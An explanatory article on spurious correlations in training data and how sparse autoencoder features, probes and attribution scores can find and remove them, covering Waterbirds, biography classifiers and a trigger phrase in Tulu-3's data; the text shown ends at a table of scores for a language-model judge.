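# Finding and removing spurious correlations in training data with interpretable features

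## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and sparse features

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical association between the label a model learns to predict and a property of the input that is irrelevant to the intended task. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a model that detects grass will label most cows correctly but fail on a cow standing on a beach. Ordinary tests rarely expose this fault because the test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs and also show cows on grass. A recent method for finding such faults uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break another model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A researcher can look through these features, identify those unrelated to the task, and then change either the model or its training data.

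The property, here the grass, is the cue. The spurious correlation is the association between cue and label in a dataset, and it need not hold where people later use the model. A shortcut is a trained model's reliance on the cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with this arrangement very well, but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned position. A rule about position fitted the training images as well as a rule about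 shape, so nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended answer.

Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, formalizes this by dividing the properties of the input into those relevant to the task and the rest. Any correlation between the label and one of the rest counts as spurious, even if it is perfect. If the task changes from sorting bird photographs by species to sorting them by habitat, the background becomes relevant and the bird becomes the spurious cue. So no statistic computed from the data alone can separate spurious correlations from the others, and at some point a person has to state the task.

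The survey also separates spurious correlations by origin. Some are world-induced. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so a representative sample of bird photographs will show that correlation. Others are sampling-induced and come from how the data was collected, as when every waterbird picture has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case of the second kind. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

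The origin of a spurious correlation affects how it harms accuracy. A correlation introduced by sampling can vanish when the data come from a different source, and accuracy then falls overall. A correlation that exists in the world mostly persists in use, so average accuracy stays high and the errors are concentrated in the exceptions, such as the duck on a lawn. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes neither problem, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many spurious cues.

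### Measuring the damage

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds image dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious cue is the background, which is either water or land. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

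Each combination of label and cue defines a group, which gives four groups of images. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) list the group sizes in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. The last column below gives the accuracy of a rule that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
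|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 95.0% |

The background-only rule gets 4,555 of 4,795 images right (95%) without using any information about the birds, but it gets every image wrong in two of the groups. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group, is therefore 0%. Average accuracy distinguishes the two kinds of rule better on the test set, where the background-only rule would score 50% because Sagawa and colleagues put each kind of bird on land and water equally often.

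Real networks fall between that rule and the intended one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way and measured 97.3% average test accuracy (weighting the groups by their share of the training set) and 60.0% in the worst group. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but little of what it learned from those 56 carried over to new ones. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is close to what the background-only rule would give.

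Worst-group accuracy varies considerably with the training recipe, so numbers from different papers are not directly comparable. LaBonte and colleagues report 81.9% on Waterbirds for a network trained with both classes weighted equally. They also note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, and a handful would matter in a group of 56 images.

CelebA is one of two other datasets that recur in this research. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) collected about 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities and had a labelling company mark forty attributes on each photograph. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues use, the label is blond or dark hair and the cue is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

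The third dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), contains 397,340 English-language biographies from the web. The task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from everything after the first sentence of their biography. The cue is gender, which the researchers inferred from the pronouns. It correlates with occupation because some occupations are mostly male and others mostly female.

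### Why a model learns the cue

The survey gives several reasons why a model often relies on the background, even though the images contain the information it needs to recognise the bird. Training rewards any rule that lowers the error, and the images and labels do not define what makes a waterbird. If the cue is simpler to learn than the intended property, the model tends to learn it first. The cue can also be less noisy than the intended property, which makes it the better predictor on the training data. Large networks add to the problem because they can memorise the few exceptions, and so lower the error without learning a better rule. The Waterbirds results fit this account, since the model used almost nothing but the background after one pass through the data and fitted the exceptions later.

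In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. The model could separate the training passages perfectly by detecting either Spanish or code. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, which were missing from training, it classified them by language.

The researchers then ran the same contest for 663 pairs drawn from 37 properties of text, testing each pair both ways round. They fitted a single number to each property, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths approximates the log-odds that the classifier favours one property over the other on the missing combinations. For pairs left out of the fit, the stronger property won 92.4% of the time. Language and leetspeak (letters swapped for digits) were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were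 among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone training a detector for them on imperfect data.

Naming the intended property in the prompt moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it in most cases, so the problem is partly that the labels leave the task ambiguous. The details are tentative because the passages were synthetic, an AI system did much of the work, and the researchers put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. Runs that tested properties of similar strength against each other were also unstable, and about 40% of them ended with a classifier that gave nearly every input the same answer.

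Deleting the cue from the input can reduce the bias without removing it. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. For each occupation, they compared how often the classifier recognised women who hold it and men who hold it. The deletion narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The gaps also still correlated with the share of women in an occupation, although the correlation fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74 across three kinds of classifier. Other words in a biography also reveal gender, and nobody can list them all in advance. That is a reason to look for the cue inside the model, which may combine these words into a single signal.

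### Sparse autoencoders

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. The individual numbers, or neurons, are usually hard to interpret because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about why. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second is that they represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

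A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ(x) is the amount of it present in x, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. A feature, which some papers call a latent, is a direction vᵢ together with its activation value fᵢ(x). The dictionary has many more features than x has dimensions, 64 times as many in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained.

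The first layer of the SAE computes the activations. In the version of Templeton and colleagues it takes a weighted sum of the entries of x for each feature, adds a constant, and replaces negative results by zero. The second layer adds up the directions. Writing x̂ for the reconstruction, which is everything on the right of the equation except the error, training minimises the average over many inputs of

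‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every unit of activation, so that only a few of the SAE's features are active at a time, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues found that the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the far smaller Pythia-70M. In both studies, the features failed to capture some of what the model computes.

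Training produces features without labels, and people add the labels afterwards by looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had nearly all its strongest activations on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Some of its weaker activations were on other bridges and monuments. To label features, Marks and colleagues also look at which output words each feature makes more likely.

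A label of this kind is a hypothesis about the feature. Templeton and colleagues showed that strong activations nearly always fit the label for a few features chosen for being easy to interpret. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature activates whenever its concept is present. Removing a cue requires that reliability, since a gender feature that misses half the mentions of gender leaves half the cue in place.

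Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, while the model runs. Zero ablation changes the vector x to x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ, and the later layers use the altered vector. Setting the activation to its average keeps the usual amount of the feature and removes only its information about the particular input. All other features and the error term are unchanged, so any trace of the cue in them remains. The change in the model's output measures how much the feature contributed. Running the model once for each of thousands of features is slow, so researchers generally use a faster estimate, the attribution score.

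### Probes

Many of the classifiers in this research are probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and picks a class based on whether the total is above a threshold. Training the probe does not change the model.

Probes are simple enough to show on paper how a cue wins. Suppose that Spanish shifts the average activation vector by u and English by −u, while code shifts it by v and prose by −v, all measured from a common midpoint. Spanish code then sits at u + v and English prose at −u − v. A probe trained on these two classes will point roughly along the line between them, the direction u + v. Now give it Spanish prose, which sits at u − v. Its score is

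(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

The score is positive, and the probe outputs "Spanish code", whenever the shift from language is longer than the shift from code. In the experiment with 37 properties, the strengths under probing closely followed the size of these shifts. The relationship was weaker in fine-tuned classifiers, and the two rankings of properties agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

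The same picture shows why ablation might help. Removing the language shift moves Spanish prose to −v. If u and v are perpendicular, its score is then −|v|², and the probe classifies it correctly without any new training examples. This works only if the dictionary contains a direction close to u and the activations already represent the intended property. There is some reason to assume the second condition holds. LaBonte and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that networks which rely on a cue have usually learned the intended properties too, but give the cue too much weight in the last layer.

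### From a feature to a repair

The first of three steps in working with features is to find candidates. One can run a dataset through a model before training a classifier and note which features correlate with each label, or train a classifier first and rank the features by attribution score.

Next, a person or a language model looks at what activates each candidate feature and decides whether the feature belongs to the task. This step brings in information about the intended task, and a mistake here either leaves the shortcut in place or removes something the classifier needed.

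The last step is either to ablate the rejected features in the model, perhaps with some retraining afterwards, or to leave the model unchanged and use the features to filter or relabel the training examples. The examples may also be preference data, which developers use to train language models and which consist of prompts with a chosen and a rejected response.

Marks and colleagues tested the first option on a profession classifier trained on a biased set, in which cue and label coincide because all the professors are male and all the nurses are female. They evaluated the result on a balanced set, where every group is equally large, and compared it with an oracle classifier trained on the balanced set. The older remedy is rebalancing, which means reweighting, resampling or adding examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. Reweighting and resampling cannot remove the correlation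 from this biased set because it contains no male nurses or female professors.

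## Finding suspect correlations by reading a dataset through a model

A researcher can look for candidate cues before training any classifier on the data by running every text in the dataset through a language model that already has an SAE and recording which features activate. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this model the reader model in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. It need not be the model that wrote the texts or the one that will later be trained on them, because the researcher is studying the texts themselves. The same reader model and SAE can therefore be used for any number of datasets.

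Their reader is Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The company Goodfire trained the SAE on activations from a million chatbot conversations. Of its 65,536 features, 61,521 have a written label. When a label looked too vague, the researchers showed a language model ten texts that activate the feature and ten that do not, asked what sets the first ten apart, and used the answer as the new label.

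The SAE produces a separate set of activations for every token, so a text of 500 tokens has 500 values for each feature. Max-pooling keeps only the largest:

zᵢ(d) = max fᵢ(xₜ), taken over all tokens t in the text d

Here xₜ is the reader's activation vector at token t. The text becomes a single vector with one number per feature. Both searches below replace each number with 1 if the feature is active anywhere in the text and 0 if it is not. The text is then represented as a list of concept tags, such as "baseball" or "slang".

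Max-pooling discards where and how often a concept occurs, so a text that mentions a dog once gets the same tag as a text about dogs. Longer texts also have more chances to activate any given feature, so if one class has longer texts, many features will look more common in it even when both classes cover the same subject matter.

### Comparing two sets of texts

The simpler search compares how often each feature is tagged in two sets of texts. It subtracts the share of texts with that tag in one set from the share in the other, then sorts the features by the difference. In a labelled dataset, the sets are the examples of each class. With biographies of nurses and professors, the features near the top of the list would probably include hospitals, universities, and female and male pronouns. The two sets can also be the chosen and rejected responses in preference data. *Anatomy of Post-Training*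 (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) develops statistical hypotheses about the concepts that separate these responses.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the search on pairs of datasets with a known difference. They compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of other films, and chatbot answers with the same answers rewritten in a different tone. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When the researchers instead gave both datasets to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference, the scores were 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the features offer no clear advantage for finding a single large difference.

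A harder test was to find what distinguishes one chatbot from nine others. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 prompts and took up to 200 features whose frequency differed most between that chatbot and the others, ignoring differences below 3 percentage points. A language model condensed these features into at most ten hypotheses, and a language model judge checked each one against every answer. The two baselines used a language model from the start to describe the differences between answers to the same prompt, and then to either summarise or cluster its descriptions.

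The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, but the baselines also found the most obvious ones. For example, both the SAE and the clustering baseline found that Grok-4 ends with an offer of further help about 46 percentage points more often than the next model. In comparisons of only two sets, the baselines' hypotheses together covered as many of the distinctive answers as the SAE's, or slightly more.

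The clearer advantage is cost. The table gives the number of tokens each method processed, in millions.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B, the model it grew out of | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

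The ratios range from just under 2 to almost 8, which Jiang and colleagues round to 2–8 times. The saving is largest in the first row because the reader processes each answer once and its tags are reused in every later comparison, whereas the baselines start over for each comparison. The ratios compare token counts, not money, and most of the SAE's tokens go through a 70-billion-parameter reader.

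### Concepts that occur together

The other search needs no classes. It looks for pairs of features that appear in the same texts more often than chance would predict. Jiang and colleagues score each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / (−log P(i, j))

P(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both i and j. The score is 0 if the features are independent, 1 if they only appear together, and −1 if they never appear together.

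Suppose that 50 of 1,000 texts are in French, 40 contain emojis, and 30 are French texts with emojis. If language and emojis were unrelated, one would expect 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 such texts. The score is

log(0.03 / 0.002) / (−log 0.03) = 2.71 / 3.51 = 0.77

The share of emoji texts that are in French, here 75%, is a more obvious measure, but it doesn't account for how common each feature is. A feature present in 90% of texts appears in about 90% of the texts that have any other feature.

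Most pairs with a high score are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet". To remove them, the researchers measure how similar the two labels are in meaning and keep only pairs with a high NPMI and a similarity below 0.2. They also discard features whose labels describe generic grammar or formatting, and pairs that activate on the same token or on neighbouring ones, since both features are then probably responding to the same thing. Nick and Lily, the project's two first authors, wrote in an earlier Alignment Forum post that a person still has to inspect the top pairs and the texts in which they occur.

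Jiang and colleagues tested this search by planting correlations in 10,000 texts, most of them from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The planted texts were in Croatian with many emojis, or explained baseball rules in slang, or argued for conservative economic views in an academic style. The last kind contains two correlations, because economics goes with both the style and the political slant. The SAE search recovered all the planted correlations, even when only ten of the 10,000 texts were planted. For comparison, they gave a language model the corpus in ten batches of 1,000 texts and asked for up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows the number of batches in which the language model named the planted correlation.

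| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison slightly favored the SAE search. The language model had to name the correlation among ten suggestions, while the SAE search returned a group of candidate pairs, which the researchers searched for keywords such as "croatian" and "emoji". Someone who did not know about the Croatian texts would have had to notice them in that group. At 0.5% and above, the language model also named every planted correlation in at least one batch.

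In real data, the search found both biases and correlations that reflect how people assembled the dataset. In 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. In 5,000 texts from the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred together with software features, and biographical features occurred together with category labels. The first pair comes from the programming forum StackExchange and the second from Wikipedia, both major sources of the Pile.

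To check such pairs, the researchers wrote new labels for both features, had a language model judge which texts contained each concept, and recomputed the NPMI. These scores were generally higher for pairs from the SAE than for pairs that a language model had proposed. One pair proposed by the language model for CivilComments was criticism of media bias and discussion of Russian election interference, but the judge found no comment in the sample that contained both.

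### A trigger phrase in Tulu-3

The most useful demonstration used the published training data of Tulu-3, an open chatbot. Jiang and colleagues looked for correlations between features of the prompt and features of the response in 10,000 prompts and their training responses. Mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompt correlated with "hope" in the response, because answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction the developers had given the model that generated the data.

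The researchers compared responses with and without the phrase and identified five properties of the prompt that might trigger it. They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and gave them to Tulu-3. It used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and featured a character, as school exercises often do. Such prompts sometimes triggered the phrase even when the task was to write code. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot of the same size, never used it.

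A language model that searched the same 10,000 examples for correlations did not find this one. It returned obvious pairs, such as a request for a translation and a translation. A language model asked for interesting correlations tends to name plausible ones. The SAE search counts features, so it finds whatever correlations are frequent, including ones nobody would have thought to ask about.

### Label errors and full stops

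Finding such faults may not require an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for yes-or-no classification and trained probes for them on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They also ranked SAE features by the difference in average activation between the two classes, much like the comparison of two sets above, but using only the last token of each text. In two datasets, the top features pointed to a fault.

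One dataset contains texts labelled by whether a person or ChatGPT-3.5 wrote them. A single feature separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random text from each class in the right order 82% of the time. The feature was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation, which have little to do with authorship. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe could score well by detecting this incidental formatting difference.

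The other dataset was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical turned out to contain errors. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. CoLA's creators had found that native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels, so some of the 25% may be due to the models applying a stricter standard.

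Kantamneni and colleagues then found that an ordinary probe, a logistic regression on the raw activations, exposed the same faults in both cases. Most of the sentences that the probe classified as ungrammatical, despite their labels, were ungrammatical. When they ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

Features still had some advantages. On the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, the single feature agreed with the language models' vote much more often than the ordinary probe did. This may be because a probe with thousands of weights can partly fit the wrong labels it trains on, or because a feature from a language model may represent grammar in a similar way to other language models. Features also come with labels that people can look up, and they split a probe's decision into parts, whereas an ordinary probe gives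 one direction that may mix several cues. The researchers first found both faults through features and checked the ordinary probe afterwards, when they knew what to look for, so it is hard to say whether they would have noticed the faults without the SAE.

The full stops also show that the design of the search affects which cues it can find. Almost every text contains a full stop, so after max-pooling a feature for full stops would be active in both classes. The co-occurrence search would probably discard the feature even earlier, because the feature's label describes formatting. A researcher who suspects cues of this kind would do better to keep the last token and the features with grammatical labels.

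### How many correlations arise by chance

With so many features, some will correlate with any label by chance. Suppose a label is unrelated to all 61,521 labelled features. If a researcher tests each feature for a difference between the classes at the usual 5% level, about 3,076 (0.05 × 61,521) will still pass.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 61,521 ≈ 0.0000008, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.9 standard errors instead of 2. For a feature present in a tenth of the texts and two classes of 1,000 texts each, the standard error is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. The correction therefore raises the smallest difference that counts as evidence from 2.6 points to 6.6. A fixed threshold of 3 points would admit about one in forty such features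 by chance.

This correction guards against even one false finding, which is stricter than an exploratory search needs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 61,521, and keeps the first k features. For a list of 200 features, the 200th p-value must be at most 0.00016, and on average at most about ten of the 200 will be false.

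Pairs are a bigger problem, since 61,521 features form about 1.9 billion of them and about 95 million would pass a 5% test by chance. NPMI does not solve this because it depends only on proportions, not on the number of texts behind them. If every feature were active in 10 of 1,000 texts, independently of the others, two features that shared four texts would score 0.67, above the cutoff of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used for real data. A given pair would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of sharing at least four texts, but 1.9 billion pairs would still produce about 2,000 false positives.

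With more texts, pairs are much less likely to pass the cutoff by luck. In a sample of 5,000 where each feature is active in 50 texts, a pair needs 16 texts in common to pass the same cutoff, while chance predicts half a text on average, so practically no pair would pass by luck. Nick and Lily also exclude very rare and very common features, whose scores are the least reliable.

The judge in Jiang and colleagues' experiments can reveal that a feature has the wrong label, but it does not protect against coincidence, because it examines the same texts in which the search found the correlation. To rule out coincidence, one can search half of the data and test the shortlist on the other half. The significance threshold then needs correcting only for the number of shortlisted candidates, so for 200 candidates it is 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. This correction matters less if the search covers the entire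 training set, because a coincidence there is still a property of the data that a model trained on it can learn.

### Wrong labels and missing features

A wrong label can mislead a researcher who scans a list of features. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to recognise places in Italy, and one feature did so with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who relied on the label would have mistaken the feature for a spurious cue, when it tracked the intended property. A wrong label can also hide a spurious cue, so the texts that activate a feature are better evidence than its label.

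A feature's label can also be broader than what the feature detects. The feature for "mentions of living rooms" detected the English phrase with an AUC of 0.99 but was not active on the French translation. A count based on this feature would miss every mention of a living room in French.

The search also cannot find a cue for which the SAE has no feature. Jiang and colleagues found no label for 4,015 of their SAE's features, and suggest that this is because Goodfire removed many of the harmful ones, so their search might miss cues that consist of harmful content. The SAE's training data also matters. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chat data but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. It also raises the case of an SAE trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. Such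 an SAE might learn one feature for both, and searching its features could not then separate the cue from the task.

Reading the data through a larger model helped on only some kinds of text. Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE with one for a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, measuring how well the features' activations matched a judge's reading of their labels. After relabelling, the larger model's features did better on chatbot responses, which resemble the data Goodfire trained both SAEs on, but there was little difference on biology abstracts and the Pile.

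### Correlations that a model does not use

A correlation that is real and correctly labeled may still be harmless. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on shortcuts in text classifiers, notes that a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with the classes. In the Spanish-versus-code test, for example, the two searches would have given both properties the same score, but the classifier relied on language.

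A list of correlations doesn't show which ones a model will learn. For Tulu-3, the researchers tested this by writing prompts that varied the suspected triggers separately. With a trained classifier, one can also compare the features' attribution scores.

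## Ranking features by their effect on a classifier and judging which are spurious

Once a classifier has been trained, a researcher can rank the features by their effect on its output and inspect only the highest-ranked ones. This requires an SAE for the classifier's underlying model, because an SAE trained on a separate reader model describes only that reader model's activations.

### The indirect effect of a feature

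The indirect effect is the change in a model's output when one feature takes a different value and the input stays the same. For a pair of inputs, Marks and colleagues define it as

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Here m is any number computed from the output, a is the feature's activation, and a_patch is its activation on the second input. The "do" means the researcher overwrites the activation and lets the later layers run as usual. In the paper's example, the inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If overwriting a feature's value in the first phrase with its value from the second changes m a lot, the feature helps the model choose between singular and plural verbs.

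Biographies rarely come in pairs that differ in a single word. For a classifier, Marks and colleagues therefore use one input at a time and set the activation to zero:

IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x), with m = −log C(y|x)

C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If ablating a feature lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. A positive effect means the feature was raising the probability of the correct label on this input, and a negative effect means the feature was lowering it. Gender features also have positive effects on the biased set.

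A feature can be active on many tokens of a biography, so the researchers add up its effects over the tokens and average over the biographies. They keep features whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They also compute the effect of the SAE's error term. If that effect is large, the classifier relies on something that the SAE's features don't capture and that nobody can inspect.

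### Gradient estimates

Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each feature by using a first-order approximation:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∂m/∂a, taken at the original activation, is the rate at which m changes with a. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all features. For ablation, a_patch is zero and the estimate becomes −a × ∂m/∂a.

This estimate assumes that m changes linearly with a. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most features but too low for those in the early layers, probably because an early feature's effect passes through many nonlinear layers before the output, and any of them can flatten the response.

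Suppose the loss is log(1 + e^(−4a)) and the feature's activation a is 1. Ablating the feature raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.693, so the true effect is 0.675. But the loss curve is almost flat at a = 1, with a gradient of −0.072, so the first-order estimate is only 0.072.

Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over N points between the two activations:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ_α (∂m/∂a at αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean)

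Marks and colleagues use N = 10 and α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. With these settings, the estimate in the example is 0.77. This is 15% too high, but much closer to the true value than 0.072, because some of the ten points lie on the steep part of the curve.

The drawback is that the computation grows with both N and the depth of the network, because only features in the same layer can share a calculation. Marks and colleagues could use the method because Pythia-70M is small.

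### The attribution score of a probe

A probe that reads the same activation vector as the SAE needs no approximation, because there are no nonlinear layers between the features and the probe's score. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, rank features for such a probe by

I = (d_a · P)(ā_pos − ā_neg)

The vector d_a is the feature's direction, P is the probe's weight vector, and ā_pos and ā_neg are the feature's mean activations on the positive and negative examples. The first factor is how much one unit of the feature adds to the probe's score. The second is how much higher the feature's mean activation is on the positive examples than on the negative ones.

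For example, a probe might separate female nurses (positive) from male professors (negative) using activation vectors with three entries. If the feature for female pronouns has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the probe has weights (0.5, 0.5, −1), their dot product is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. If the feature's mean activation is 3.0 for the nurses and 0.5 for the professors, its attribution score is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. The table adds three more invented features.

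| Feature | d_a · P | Mean for nurses | Mean for professors | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Universities | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.26 |
| Hospitals | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Full stops | 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.06 |

The feature for full stops has the highest activations but hardly any attribution, because both classes contain about equally many full stops. The university feature ranks high because it lowers the probe's score mainly for professors, which also separates the classes.

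The attribution scores of all features, plus a contribution from the SAE's error, add up to the difference between the two classes' average probe scores. Ablating the pronoun feature shrinks that difference by exactly 1.75. The ablation may still change few predictions if the other features keep most examples on the same side of the threshold.

Karvonen and colleagues take the features with the largest absolute scores. They found no principled way to choose the number, and larger models needed more. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they used up to 50 features.

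### Why the scores cannot identify the cue

The scores alone can't show that the feature for female pronouns is spurious and the one for hospitals is not. Gender and profession coincide in the biased set, so the scores would be the same if the task were to classify gender. A person has to specify which property the classifier should predict and which is the spurious cue.

Karvonen and colleagues showed how arbitrary the roles are. They trained probes on biased sets for two pairs of professions, then measured on balanced sets how often the probes' output matched the person's gender and how often it matched their profession.

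| Model | Professions | Matches gender | Matches profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | 77% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | 86% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | 64% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | 69% | 80% |

The two percentages can add up to at most 150%, because gender and profession point to different answers for half of the balanced set. All four probes came within a percentage point of that limit, so they almost always answered correctly when gender and profession agreed. They differed in which one they followed when the two conflicted.

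The Pythia probes relied more on gender, so the researchers ablated gender features to classify professions better. The Gemma probes relied more on profession, so the researchers instead ablated profession features to classify gender better. The probes' reliance also depended on how they were trained. With a large batch size, Gemma's probe matched gender less than 55% of the time, and the researchers reduced the batch size to make it rely more evenly on gender and profession.

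One can train a second probe to predict the spurious cue and ablate the features with the highest attribution scores for that probe, which avoids judging features individually. But someone has to identify the cue in advance and label examples of it.

### Human and language-model judges

Marks and colleagues judged the 67 features of their profession classifier by hand. To infer what each feature detects, they looked at the passages and tokens from the Pile that activated it most. To infer how it affects the model's output, they looked at the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. In biographies of women, some features raised the probability of words associated with women. Inspecting features this way requires extra text but no extra labels.

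When Marks and colleagues tried to judge individual neurons in the profession classifier, they could interpret essentially none of them and gave up. Crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and rated the features that affected the model's output as more interpretable than randomly chosen ones.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they wanted to repeat the procedure for many SAEs. The prompt shows the five passages that activate the feature most, out of 10,000 random web texts, and the five tokens it promotes most. Four worked examples demonstrate the scoring. The judge summarises the passages and the tokens, explains its decision, and rates how closely the feature relates to each concept, such as gender or nursing:

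| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most passages and promoted tokens clearly relate to the concept |
| 3 | About half relate directly |
| 2 | Some passages relate directly and others distantly |
| 1 | No passage relates directly, but single tokens may relate distantly |
| 0 | No relation, even to the broader field |

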